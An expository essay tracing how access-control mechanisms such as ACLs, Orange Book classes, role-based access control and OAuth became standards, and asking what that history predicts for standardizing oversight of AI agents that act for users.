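# How Security Controls Became Standards, and What That Predicts for the Oversight of AI Agents

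## Access control and the ways a standard is made

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which person or program may do what to which resource. Nearly every system that holds something worth protecting has some form of it. Engineers worked out many of its basic ideas for the multiuser computers of the late 1960s and 1970s, and those ideas still govern access in cloud services and AI agents. AI agents are systems built on an AI model that choose and carry out actions through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. How a control spreads from one group's proposal to most large organizations depends as much on economics as on technology.

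### One shared folder

An access control list (ACL) is attached to a resource and specifies who may use it and how. For example, a small firm might keep its price lists in a shared folder. Marketing staff write the price lists and IT staff only need to read them, so the folder's ACL lets marketing read and write, lets IT read, and gives everyone else no access. IDPro, an association of identity-management professionals, explains ACLs with almost the same example.

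When Dana in marketing wants to open a folder, Dana is the subject and the folder is the resource, which older texts call the "object". "May write to this folder" is a permission. *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010) describes a permission as an operation that a user may perform on a specific object. The operation can be as simple as reading a file or as complex as transferring money.

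Two checks take place when Dana opens the folder. Authentication confirms that the person at the keyboard is Dana, using a password or a fingerprint. A cash machine does the same with a card and a PIN. Authorization determines whether Dana may do what she asks. The two fail in different ways. If a thief has Dana's password, authentication fails to stop the thief, and authorization works as designed and gives the thief Dana's access. If an honest employee has too many permissions, authentication works correctly, but authorization allows more than it should.

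The definition of a subject in the *Glossary* of digital identity terms from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, includes devices, software and services as well as people. Within the guidelines that the glossary accompanies, however, a subject is a human being. NIST (2025) released the final version of those guidelines in July 2025, after almost four years of work, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments.

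An ACL makes it easy to see who can open the folder. It is much harder to see everything Dana can open, because someone has to check every list in the firm. The lists also become outdated. O'Connor and Loomis observe that people ask for permissions they lack but rarely ask to lose those they no longer need. If Dana moves to accounts, she gains the accounting permissions and probably keeps the marketing ones. The usual remedy is the principle of least privilege, which gives each subject only the permissions its tasks require. Applying it strictly takes a lot of administrators' time, and a firm can restrict permissions too much. An employee with too few permissions may borrow a colleague's account to get the work done, and then the firm's records no longer show who did what.

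### Owners or a central policy

In most offices, whoever creates a folder can give other people access to it. This is discretionary control, in which the owner decides who has access. It is convenient, but actual access can differ from what management intended, because anyone with the right to share can share too widely.

Under mandatory control, a central policy determines who can access each resource, and owners cannot override it. Every resource carries a label, every subject holds a clearance, and the system compares the two. Suppose the firm labels its payroll file "confidential" and clears only the partners and the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper then cannot give an intern access to the file, and a program the bookkeeper runs cannot copy payroll data into a folder that interns can read. Without that rule on copying, a faulty or malicious program could leak anything its user was allowed to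 see.

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover, gave both kinds of control their official definitions. The department had issued a first version in August 1983 to address a problem dating from the late 1960s, which was how the armed forces could keep secrets on computers that many people shared. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a history by one of the people who reviewed the criteria before publication, gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command. The command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission, and it wanted to process those missions on mainframes that uncleared staff also used.

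The Orange Book sorted computer systems into classes, starting with D for minimal protection. Classes C1 and C2 required discretionary control, and C2 added an audit log, among other things. Mandatory control began at B1 and grew stricter through B2 and B3. A1, the highest class, required mathematical verification of the design. Manufacturers could look up what to build, and military buyers could write a class into a purchasing specification.

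Access control based on clearance levels suited an organization that already classified its documents and cleared its people, but it suited businesses much less well. A sales clerk and a warehouse clerk need access to different information, and neither needs a higher clearance than the other. A deeper mismatch was that the Department of Defense wrote of a "particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data", while companies often worry more about improper changes to data. An embezzler, for example, may alter a figure without reading anything secret.

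David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, made this case in detail in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that integrity, meaning that the data stay correct, is the primary concern in the data processing that runs a business and controls its assets. Their policy rests on two devices drawn from ordinary commercial practice. The first is the well-formed transaction, which lets staff change the books only through approved procedures that keep them consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping matches every debit with a credit. The second is separation of duty, so that the person who orders goods cannot also approve the payment. Permissions under this policy tie a user to a procedure and to the data that procedure may touch. A secrecy policy has no equivalent, so it would not stop an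 employee with the highest clearance from inventing a supplier and paying it.

Later losses proved them right. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders had a combination of permissions that let him create fictitious trades. O'Connor and Loomis report that the fraud cost the bank €4.9 billion.

In October 1987 the National Computer Security Center, the unit of the National Security Agency that ran Orange Book evaluations, co-sponsored a workshop in response to the paper's criticism. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes the workshop as a foundation for defining a model of integrity. Role-based access control, which gives permissions to job roles and then assigns people to those roles, was one later way to meet the same commercial need.

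The center expected vendors to start at C2 and work up to higher classes, but by 1990, according to Lipner, only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or above, compared with 12 completed evaluations at C2. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system that year because it could not find enough customers. Commercial buyers did not want mandatory controls, and even in a military experiment with email, a strict version proved almost unusable. The government turned to a more modest rule with the slogan "C2 by '92", which required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. The rule had some effect, as the number of evaluations completed each year across all classes rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994. In 1999 an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book.

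The features of C2 are now common, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. The upper classes did not become common, despite official approval and the backing of a very large buyer, the government. Lipner judges that government was too small a share of the market to change how vendors built their products.

### Routes to a standard

A control can come into general use in several ways. Formal approval is the most orderly, but it doesn't guarantee use. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) describes the first steps: someone identifies a need and submits a proposal to a recognized body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the body agrees to take it on, and a committee of experts and interested parties writes a draft. Getting the draft approved is harder. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) explains that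 most accredited bodies require a large majority and a formal reply to every good-faith objection. Most of these bodies cannot make anyone use the result, and their approval works mainly as a signal of where the market is going.

Firms that find this too slow often go to an industry consortium. Farrell and Simcoe include in this category both small groups of companies that maintain a single connector and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's protocols. The IETF later approved OAuth, which lets a program act for a user without holding the user's password. A consortium can write its own rules on membership, fees and patents. Some move quickly, but delays at the IETF grew as the internet became a commercial platform and more money depended on each decision.

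For dating when a control became a standard, it is useful to define a formal standard as a specification approved by a recognized body with a published procedure. This definition includes specifications that the IETF approves and excludes a document that three vendors post on a website, even if it is widely admired.

Market dominance can make a design a de facto standard, one that most of the market uses whether or not any body has approved it. Sometimes rival designs compete until one wins, and sometimes the owner of a platform sets the terms, as Apple does for iPhone applications. Economic theory suggests a trade-off, which Farrell and Simcoe take from an earlier model, in which committees are more likely than market contests to reach agreement but take longer. Contests can also delay adoption because buyers who fear backing the loser put off buying, as seems to have happened with 56K modems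 in the 1990s. The firm that already sells the dominant product tends to resist any design that makes it easier for customers to leave.

The last way to make a standard is to compel its use, by law or through purchasing. NIST writes its Federal Information Processing Standards for federal departments and agencies to adopt. A large enough private buyer can have a similar effect; Walmart helped settle the specification for radio-frequency tags by committing to one. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and argues that suppliers adapt their products to win lucrative government contracts, but concedes that compliance costs can shut out smaller competitors. The Orange Book suggests another limit. A purchasing rule led vendors to meet C2, which many of their products could reach with additions, but did not get them to offer systems that few other customers wanted.

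Real cases mix these routes. The modem contest ended in a compromise protocol that combined elements of both sides' technology, and Microsoft submitted its Office document formats to ISO after requests from the European Union. In other cases, no design is agreed on, and the rival designs all stay in use because software translates between them. Consolidation is the point when most new products implement one design, or a few compatible ones, for a given function.

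### Four dates

Histories as untidy as these are hard to compare without fixed points. Four dates serve for every control:

- First public proposal: someone publishes a general description of the design that others could build from.
- First commercial product: a customer can buy or subscribe to something that implements it.
- Approved specification: a recognized body approves a written version through its published procedure.
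- Use by half: half of the relevant organizations, or half of the relevant users, have the control in operation.

The events in the list can happen in any order, and some never happen. Products came first for role-based access control. NIST traces simple role features in commercial applications to the 1970s, well before the general model of 1992 and the approved standard of 2004. A dominant firm can get half the market to adopt a design without an approved specification. The strict mandatory access control in the Orange Book's upper classes had a published model, working products and a government specification by 1985, but it never reached half of ordinary organizations. In 2014, Lipner found little use of such products outside some specialized national security work.

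Use by half is the least definite of the four, because its date depends heavily on what one counts. O'Connor and Loomis estimate that role-based access control reached half of users around 2010, but they looked only at organizations with more than 500 employees and counted every user who had at least some permissions managed through roles. Someone with one role-based permission and forty individual ones counts in full. A stricter test would give a later date, and a count of organizations with at least one such system would probably give an earlier one.

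### What counts as agent oversight

Suppose the firm now gives Dana an AI agent that reads incoming invoices and pays them. Agent oversight covers identifying the agent, limiting its permissions, recording its actions, obtaining approval for risky steps, and stopping it. Training a model to behave well and testing it before release can serve the same purpose, but they are separate from oversight and have different standards.

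Most of the five controls have clear precedents. Identification, access rules and a protected audit log are among the Orange Book's six fundamental requirements. Approval by a second party resembles the separation of duty that Clark and Wilson took from bookkeeping, as when the agent prepares a large payment and Dana releases it. Stopping has the weakest precedent. None of the Orange Book's requirements covers halting a program partway through a task it had permission to begin, when an agent paying invoices may already have paid half of them.

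An agent is also hard to describe in the existing terms. It is a program with its own identity, but it acts for Dana, so the firm needs to know about both. Under this arrangement, called delegation, one party lets another act for it within limits, and both identities stay on record. If an ACL lists only "Dana", the firm cannot use it to tell her payments from the agent's.

How well do the earlier controls predict which of these five functions will become standard, by which route and how soon, and which firms will benefit?

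## Role-based access control, from a 1992 paper to a 2004 standard

Between March and June 1991, NIST researchers interviewed about 120 people in 28 organizations about how they protected their computer systems. The Computer Security Act of 1987 had made NIST responsible for security standards for the federal government's unclassified systems, and the Orange Book only partly met those systems' needs. *Assessing Federal and Commercial Information Security Needs* (Ferraiolo, Gilbert and Lynch, 1992) reported what the 17 federal agencies, ten companies and one state government wanted.

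Many of these organizations wanted to control access centrally but found ACLs clumsy, because the lists needed updating whenever someone joined, changed jobs or left. Yet they already decided access by job. In a veterans' hospital, doctors could prescribe drugs, pharmacists could only dispense them, and a doctor could not pass the right to prescribe on to a nurse. A large insurance company gave each unit a fixed set of transactions. The unit's administrator could add or remove staff but could not give the transactions to anyone outside the unit. Vendors sold add-on packages that granted access by function, but Ferraiolo and colleagues found no standard that would make such controls widely available.

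The survey is good evidence that some large organizations needed roles, but weaker evidence of how common that need was. Participants volunteered, half of the organizations were in the Washington and Baltimore area, and the researchers asked readers not to treat the findings as conclusive.

### Roles before the model

Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu recall in *RBAC Standard Rationale* (2007) that some banking systems had simple role features in the 1970s, though not always under that name. Many mainframe security packages had an operator role that could reach every resource but not change permissions, a security-officer role that could do the reverse, and an auditor role that could read the logs. In *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996), Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues noted similar administrative roles in Novell's NetWare and Microsoft's Windows NT. The database product Oracle 7 also had roles,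 and the drafters of the next standard for the database language SQL were considering them on that basis.

Operating systems also had groups. On a Unix computer, two files record which users belong to which groups, so an administrator can easily list a group's members. Finding out what the group may do generally requires searching the whole file system, because each file carries its own permissions, which its owner can set. Sandhu and colleagues proposed a two-part test to distinguish roles from groups. Listing a role's permissions should be about as easy as listing its members, and only a few people should be able to change either. Many mechanisms that vendors called role-based failed at least one part of the test.

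David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of NIST offered a general definition of role-based access control at a security conference in Baltimore in October 1992. Their paper, *Role-Based Access Controls*, acknowledged that commercial systems already used roles widely, and cited a database design and the authentication devices that banks used. Those systems had no agreed definition, so nobody could evaluate them as the government evaluated products against the Orange Book.

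The paper's formal core is three rules. A user can carry out a transaction only if the user has an active role, the user is authorized to take that role, and the role is authorized to perform the transaction. A transaction is a procedure together with the data it accesses, much as in Clark and Wilson's policy, but permission to perform it belongs to a role instead of a named individual. The paper uses a bank to show why permissions apply to procedures instead of files. A teller who enters a deposit and a supervisor who corrects one need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, so file permissions cannot separate the two jobs the way permissions on procedures can.

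The rules are worded "only if", so holding the right role is necessary but may not be enough. A hospital can also limit doctors to their own patients' charts. NIST later cited this wording in response to the concern that a general "doctor" role would expose every patient's records.

### The model in full

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) presented the model in close to its final form. It defines a user as a person, but notes that the concept could extend to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents". A role is a job function within an organization. When a user logs in, they open a session and activate some or all of their roles in it.

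Write U, R, P and S for the sets of users, roles, permissions and sessions. The core of the model then consists of two assignment relations and two conditions on sessions:

- User assignment: UA ⊆ U × R. Each entry pairs one user with one role.
- Permission assignment: PA ⊆ P × R. Each entry pairs one permission with one role.
- Active roles: roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}. In session s, a user can activate only roles that the user holds.
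- Available permissions: perms(s) = {p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r in roles(s)}. The session has the permissions of its active roles and no others.

Both assignments are many-to-many. Dana can hold several roles, a role can have many members, and several roles can include the same permission. RBAC has no direct link between a user and a permission, which is the main difference from an ACL. NIST describes the direct link in group-based systems as a "loophole", because an administrator who has reviewed every group may still miss permissions that someone gave to Dana alone.

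A role hierarchy lets one role inherit from another. The notation r₁ ≥ r₂ means that r₁ is senior to r₂, so r₁ has all of r₂'s permissions and every member of r₁ also counts as a member of r₂. Mathematically the hierarchy is a partial order: every role inherits from itself, inheritance carries down a chain, and two different roles cannot inherit from each other. With a hierarchy, the users and permissions of a role are:

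- Authorized users: AU(r) = {u : (u, r′) ∈ UA for some r′ ≥ r}.
- Authorized permissions: AP(r) = {p : (p, r′) ∈ PA for some r′ ≤ r}.

If "accounts supervisor" is senior to "payables clerk", a supervisor can do whatever a clerk can, so an administrator does not have to list the clerk's permissions twice.

Static separation of duty restricts which roles one person can hold. The firm names a set of roles, rs, and a number n of at least 2. For every user u, the condition is:

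|{r ∈ rs : u ∈ AU(r)}| < n

With rs = {request payment, approve payment} and n = 2, nobody can hold both roles. A firm that divides purchasing into four roles might set a looser limit of n = 3, so that one person can hold any two of them but not three. The condition counts inherited roles as well as assigned ones, since otherwise a senior role could combine two that the firm meant to keep apart. Sandhu and colleagues warned that separation also breaks down if the same person has two user identifiers.

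Dynamic separation of duty restricts which roles a person can use together. It also takes a set rs and a number n, but the condition applies to every session s:

|roles(s) ∩ rs| < n

The 2001 proposal gives the example of someone authorized as both a cashier and a cashier supervisor. A supervisor can approve corrections to a cashier's open drawer. To act as supervisor, this person must first drop the cashier role, which forces the drawer closed.

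Ferraiolo and Kuhn had described a different dynamic rule in 1992. One person could hold both the payment initiator and payment authorizer roles, but could not authorize a payment he or she had initiated. A system has to record who initiated each payment to enforce this rule. The 2001 condition checks only the roles active in a single session, so Dana could initiate a payment in the morning, log out, and approve it in the afternoon. A firm that wants the 1992 rule has to add its own check.

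### Counting assignments

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees in 20 job functions, each employee has one function, and each function needs 50 permissions. If administrators grant permissions directly, they must maintain 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 assignments. With one role per function, user-to-role assignment (UA) has 1,000 entries and permission-to-role assignment (PA) has 20 × 50 = 1,000, for a total of 2,000. When an employee changes jobs, an administrator deletes one UA entry and adds another, instead of withdrawing up to 50 permissions and granting up to 50 new ones. This makes employees less likely to keep permissions from old jobs, provided that someone deletes the old entry.

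A hierarchy can reduce the total further. If all 20 functions share 30 of their 50 permissions, the firm can attach those 30 to a general "employee" role that the other roles inherit from. PA then has 30 + (20 × 20) = 430 entries and the hierarchy has 20 links, which brings the total to 1,450.

The savings depend on having far fewer roles than people. If each of u employees has one role, and there are r roles with p permissions each, the firm needs u + r × p assignments with roles and u × p without them. With 1,000 employees and 50 permissions per role, the two are equal at 980 roles, so a firm that creates a special role for nearly everyone saves nothing. An ACL that lists groups instead of individuals achieves much of the same saving. Ferraiolo and colleagues deliberately kept the core of their 2001 proposal small enough that well-designed group mechanisms, already in wide use, would qualify.

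### From the first products to the vote

According to NIST's project page, *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, vendors including IBM, Sybase, Secure Computing and Siemens "began developing" products based on the model in 1994. NIST's *RBAC Library* records that IBM also filed a European patent application that year, which cited Ferraiolo and Kuhn's work as the closest earlier invention. Customers probably could not buy products based on the model until after 1994. In December 1995, NIST's *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control* still described the technique as largely at the demonstration stage, and Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) wrote in *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* that systems were "now beginning to emerge". Products with simpler roles of their own, such as Oracle 7, were already on sale.

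Sandhu and colleagues at George Mason University and SETA Corporation developed the 1996 framework, partly funded by NIST contracts. They saw that "role-based" could mean anything from a simple feature to an elaborate system, so they divided the model into parts. RBAC₀ had users, roles, permissions and sessions. RBAC₁ added hierarchies, RBAC₂ added constraints such as separation of duty, and RBAC₃ combined everything. They replaced the 1992 paper's tree-shaped hierarchy with a partial order, so that a project supervisor could inherit permissions from both the programmer and test engineer roles.

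Their constraints went well beyond separation of duty. A department could have only one chair, for example, or an employee might have to join a project before becoming one of its testers. They also sketched a second set of roles for the administrators who manage the first set, because a large organization might have thousands of roles. They left control over sequences of operations, such as the steps that turn a purchase requisition into an order, out of scope. They thought other controls, built on top of roles, should handle those sequences.

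At a workshop in Berlin in July 2000, Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn presented a proposal for a unified standard that combined the two lines of work. Its abstract, which NIST reproduces, describes four cumulative levels: flat, hierarchical, constrained and symmetric. The symmetric level required a system to be able to list each role's permissions. Trent Jaeger and Jonathon Tidswell published a rebuttal at the same workshop. According to *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control* (Li, Byun and Bertino, 2007), Jaeger and Tidswell found many concepts vague or too restrictive, argued that the levels above the first were independent extensions that did not belong in a sequence, and wanted the standard to cover role administration.

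The 2001 revision accepted part of this and replaced the levels with a mandatory core and three optional components, for hierarchies, static separation and dynamic separation. It also specified the functions that a product should provide, such as adding a user to a role or checking a request. The drafters admitted a feature only if researchers understood it well and at least one commercial or reference implementation existed. This rule excluded the administrative roles and most of the 1996 constraints. The standard also followed existing products closely. The ability to list a role's permissions, half of the test that Sandhu and colleagues had set in 1996, became optional because many well-accepted systems could not do it.

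In October 2001 the proposal went to the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), the main US body for standards in computing and communications. The final vote came more than 18 months later, and at least one vendor objected before then. Hal Lockhart of BEA Systems, a business software company, sent his *Comments on BSR INCITS 359* to NIST and others in June 2003. He supported roles in principle but thought the model too limited, since real access decisions also depend on factors such as the time of day and the network location of the request. He added that under controlled delegation, a system has to consider both the original requester and the intermediary. He also doubted that the model would work at large scale, where one role might carry millions of permissions across thousands of servers.

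Lockhart's main concern was the effect of official approval. He saw no objective way to tell whether a product conformed, and nothing to ensure that two conforming products would work together. He feared that if government agencies and companies still required conformance in the products they bought, each vendor would build its own incompatible version and then defend it to keep competitors out. He suggested calling the document a "recommendation" or a "model", or sending it to an open industry body that would write interoperability standards. The drafters had already conceded part of his point in 2001, when they wrote that the specification was not intended to produce interoperability by itself.

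INCITS and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted the standard as INCITS 359-2004 on February 11, 2004, more than eleven years after the Baltimore paper. It gave buyers and vendors a common vocabulary and a list of functions to put in a purchasing specification, but no format for moving roles between vendors' products.

### The critique and the reply

Li and colleagues at Purdue University supported the standard but found mistakes in its formulas. The definition of authorized permissions had its inequality reversed. Read literally, it gave junior roles the permissions of senior ones, so a cashier would have had the supervisor's powers. Another formula, meant to limit hierarchies to simple trees, allowed no more than two levels. These mistakes were already in the 2001 text, and the review had not caught them. Liu and Stoller also published a corrected specification in *Role-Based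 Access Control*. The *Critique* warned that such flaws could lead vendors to build products that behaved differently, which would defeat the standard's purpose. In their reply, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu thanked the critics for finding technical errors and said that an amendment could correct them, typically in a few months. They resisted most of the five design changes that Li and colleagues proposed.

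Li and colleagues wanted to move sessions out of the standard's mandatory core. Enterprise management products, such as IBM's Tivoli and SAM Jupiter, assign people to roles centrally and then adjust accounts, groups and ACLs on many systems. Users log in to those systems, so the management product has no sessions and cannot conform. Yet such products were among the strongest reasons to use roles. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that sessions distinguish roles from ordinary groups, because without them every role is always active and users may have more access than a task requires. They added that a management product and the systems it controls could meet the standard together. That answer is reasonable for a running installation but less useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the management product conforms on its own.

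Li and colleagues also wanted the standard to allow systems that let a user activate only one role at a time, as Security-Enhanced Linux did. An auditor can then check each role separately. If users can combine roles, the auditor has to consider the combinations, and ten roles allow 1,023 of them. Single activation also has a safer default, since an administrator must do extra work to permit a combination rather than to forbid one. Defenders of the standard replied that restricting people to one role would produce very broad roles, constant logging in and out, or several accounts per person. Part of this objection doesn't apply, because the proposal limited how many roles a user could activate at once, not how many a user could hold. The concern about broad roles does apply, but Li and colleagues had already argued that a user with many narrow roles can have just as much power, and that it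 is harder to notice.

A smaller dispute concerned duplicate records. The standard defined both the user-assignment relation and a function that lists each role's users, and its administrative operations updated the two separately. Each can be computed from the other, so Li and colleagues wanted the standard to maintain one and derive the other, which would keep the two consistent. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu said that the extra definitions made the model easier to read and that developers could store the data however they liked.

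Li and colleagues' fourth proposal was that systems record the inheritance links that administrators explicitly add to a role hierarchy and calculate the implied ones. Suppose a project manager role inherits from both the engineer and the quality-assurance (QA) roles. Before a product release, the firm temporarily lets engineers inherit the QA role as well, so the manager role now inherits QA through engineer. The standard's delete operation works only on immediate links, so when the firm removes the temporary link, the manager also loses QA. The opposite policy, which preserves every implied link, would let an architect role that inherited only from engineer keep QA permissions after the engineers had lost them.

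Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu answered that they had chosen the partial order for flexibility, and that a firm could handle a temporary arrangement through delegation. They also wrote that the standard retains implied links after a deletion. However, the 2001 text allows a product to keep or drop those links, and so does a passage that Li and colleagues quote from the approved standard. The critics had the better case on this point, because two products could follow the standard and leave the same manager with different permissions.

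The last proposal concerned what inheritance means in practice. A senior role might make its members eligible for the junior role, give them the junior role's permissions directly, or activate the junior role whenever they activate the senior one. Li and colleagues showed that the choice affects security. For example, a system might forbid the roles "payment initiator" and "payment approver" from being active together, but have a different supervisor role inherit from each. A user who activates both supervisor roles gets both sets of permissions. If the system does not also activate the junior roles, the check on active roles finds no violation. Li and colleagues concluded from the standard's function definitions that it left this gap open.

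The reply called Li and colleagues' analysis incomplete and argued that a concept whose meaning varied with the circumstances would confuse practitioners. It also rejected the claim that users could not activate the junior role directly, and dismissed the rest of the discussion on that basis. But Li and colleagues had made that claim only about the third kind of inheritance taken alone, and the reply did not address the gap in dynamic separation.

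An INCITS task group worked on an update from 2007 to 2012, and the revised edition, INCITS 359-2012, is dated May 29, 2012. In 2010, Kuhn and two colleagues discussed revisions that would combine roles with attributes of the user and the request. According to NIST, the 2012 edition still consists of a reference model and a functional specification, and its basic elements are still users, roles, permissions, operations and objects. A separate draft, INCITS 459, covered interoperability, which was Lockhart's main concern.

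A firm that adopts the standard still has to decide which roles it needs. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu wrote in 2007 that the major issues users raised were about constructing roles and hierarchies, and that researchers and practitioners broadly agreed this work was difficult and costly.

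## OAuth spread and XACML stalled, 2002 to 2014

Roles organize access within one organization. By the early 2000s, employees also needed to use other companies' websites, and each new site required another account and password. The Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) removed the need for the extra passwords. When Dana opens a supplier's site, the site sends her browser to her own firm's login page. The firm checks her password and returns a signed statement of who she is, written in the data format XML, which the supplier accepts.

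OASIS, a consortium that publishes standards for business software, approved SAML 1.0 in November 2002. The Liberty Alliance, an industry consortium, extended it to link customers' accounts across firms, and a university project called Shibboleth also extended it. OASIS merged their work into SAML 2.0, which it approved in March 2005. Microsoft, IBM and others backed a rival called WS-Federation, and Microsoft's products supported it for years. But SAML became the usual way for a business to connect its own login to outside services.

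OAuth gives a program a token, a piece of data that shows what the program may do for a user. Most large online services now use OAuth to share data. The Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) lets a firm write its access rules in one place and have many applications consult them. XACML never came into general use, although OASIS approved it in February 2003, more than four years before the first OAuth specification.

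### A calendar app without the password

Before OAuth, an app that needed data from a user's account at another service usually asked for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The app had to store the password, often in readable form, and could reach far more than it needed. The user could not cut off one app without changing the password, which cut off all of them. A break-in at any app exposed everything the password protected.

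Suppose Dana wants a scheduling app to find free times in her calendar. The app's developer has already registered it with the calendar provider and received an identifier and a secret. The usual OAuth 2.0 sequence has five steps:

1. Request: the app sends Dana's browser to the provider's authorization server, along with the app's identifier, the access it wants and the address to send her back to.
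2. Consent: Dana logs in on the provider's own page, which asks whether the app may read her calendar. The app never sees her password.
3. Code: if she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the app with a one-time code, which should expire within ten minutes.
4. Token: the app sends the code and its own secret directly to the authorization server, which returns an access token.
5. Use: the app presents the token with each request to the calendar service, which checks it and returns the events.

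Using a code keeps the token out of Dana's browser, where other software could copy it. The code does pass through the browser, but a thief who copies it can't exchange it for a token without the app's secret. OAuth 2.0 also allowed a shortcut, the implicit grant, that sent the token straight to the browser. The draft of OAuth 2.1 removes that option.

Each token has a scope, a list of words such as "calendar.read" that each add some access. The provider chooses the words, so an app written for one provider's scopes may need changes to work with another's. The token expires, perhaps after an hour. To avoid asking Dana again, the provider can give the app a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens with the same scope or a narrower one.

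OAuth therefore supports delegation in a way that a shared password cannot. The provider can verify both that the user gave permission and which program is making the request (Hammer-Lahav, 2010, *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol*). But the permission is fairly coarse. A scope that covers Dana's whole calendar cannot by itself keep the app out of one confidential meeting.

### From web companies to the IETF

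*OAuth*, a guide for web developers, traces the project to Blaine Cook at Twitter in November 2006. People from Google and from OpenID, a project for logging in to many websites with one identity, soon joined, and the group had a stable version 1.0 in October 2007. When the final text appeared that December, the web developer Simon Willison (2007) wrote in *5th December 2007* that he expected to see it "all over the place" within months.

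OAuth 1.0 required the app to sign its requests. The app typically combined the contents of each request with a timestamp and a random value, then computed a signature using its own secret and a second secret that came with the token. The provider repeated the calculation and refused the request if the signatures differed. Someone who intercepted a token could not use it without the secrets.

In April 2009 developers found a flaw in the OAuth protocol itself that Willison (2009), in *23rd April 2009*, called a "show-stopper". An attacker could log in to a legitimate app, start connecting it to a data provider, stop before the approval page, and send a victim the link to that page. According to the advisory, which CGISecurity (2009) reproduced, the victim would see the provider's real approval page for a real app and could not detect the attack. If the victim approved, the attacker could complete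 the connection and reach the victim's data through the app.

The large providers reacted within days. A developer had raised a related weakness, the unsigned return address, on the OAuth mailing list on April 17 (*Guess it's time to wait for OAuth 1.1*, 2009). Twitter turned off OAuth on April 20, and the advisory appeared on April 23. Liquidmatrix Security Digest quoted Twitter as saying that Yahoo and others had also suspended it. According to Sanford, a developer at Twitter, the OAuth group had asked all vendors to keep the details secret until the announcement. Twitter then restored the service with temporary protections. It shortened the life of the temporary token that starts a connection and sent users only to the return address that each app had registered.

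The group had reached a third draft of the repaired protocol by May 19, according to *Updating Ruby OAuth Consumers to 1.0a* (mojodna, 2009), and it published the revision in June. The app now had to give its return address in the first signed request. The provider also sent a new verification code through the browser of the person who consented, and the app needed that code to get the token. An attacker who had only started the process would not have the code. Some software took longer to fix, and *perl-net-oauth* (2009), a security notice for the Linux distribution Fedora, dates the repair of one OAuth library to October.

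The IETF published the revised OAuth 1.0 as RFC 5849 in April 2010. This informational document recorded an existing design and stated that it was not an internet standard. An IETF working group was already writing a different version for formal approval. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, Recordon and Hardt, 2011), the group's July 2011 draft, listed its editors' affiliations as Yahoo, Facebook and Microsoft. The RFC Editor announced the finished version on October 12, 2012, in *RFC 6749 on The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012). OAuth 2.0 was not compatible with 1.0, and its basic design had no request signatures.

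### Hammer's resignation

The June 2012 draft of *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hammer-Lahav, Recordon and Hardt, 2012) listed three editors, the first being Eran Hammer, who had earlier published as Hammer-Lahav. Hammer resigned in July and called the new version bad in a widely read blog post. The final text, published in October, named only Dick Hardt as editor.

One of his objections was to the lack of signatures. An OAuth 2.0 token is usually a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. The design relies on HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, to keep tokens private. CIO's *OAuth 2.0 security used by Facebook, others called weak* reported his earlier argument that encryption stops eavesdroppers but does not ensure that the recipient is honest. If an app sends a bearer token to an impostor's server, the impostor can use it.

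Hammer also objected that OAuth had turned from a protocol into a framework with so many options that two correct implementations might not work together. He blamed a "strong and unbridgeable conflict between the web and enterprise worlds", in which makers of corporate identity products had added requirements that web developers did not need.

In *Re: Oauth blog post*, Tschofenig (2012) told the IETF's general mailing list that it was not unusual for an editor to step down after losing a design argument. The discussion then turned to who writes standards. In an exchange that Bray quoted to the list, Dale Worley of Avaya complained that companies building a standard into their products tend to dominate the work, while the people who will use it are absent. Tschofenig answered that most web developers should never have to read the specification, because they could use a library someone else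 had written.

Tim Bray, who worked at Google, gave the most practical defense of OAuth 2.0 (Bray 2012). He had used it heavily for months and found that it worked and was much better than what Google had offered before. For a large and growing share of Google's APIs, he wrote, it was "OAuth 2 or nothing". He agreed with Hammer that corporate requirements had made the work harder. He also doubted that code written for Google would work unchanged with Facebook, but did not know whether that made OAuth 2.0 a failure.

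James Roper, a developer commenting on Bray's post, thought Google was a poor test because so many people wanted access to its services that someone would have written the missing software for any protocol it chose. A small company lacked that demand and needed a specification that worked without extra effort.

Forrester's *Identity Protocol Gut Check*, written by an analyst who chaired a group building on OAuth, disputed the idea that businesses and consumers had separate requirements. It argued that those requirements were merging because both increasingly used the same online services. The analyst added that Hammer was free to argue for purer designs because he had no product that depended on the outcome.

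Hammer was right about interoperability. In the approved text, Hardt wrote that the specification alone was "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations" and left it to later documents to narrow the choices. Hal Lockhart had made the same criticism of the role standard in 2003. Both standards were still widely used. Developers who wanted to reach Google's and Facebook's users were willing to write separate code for each.

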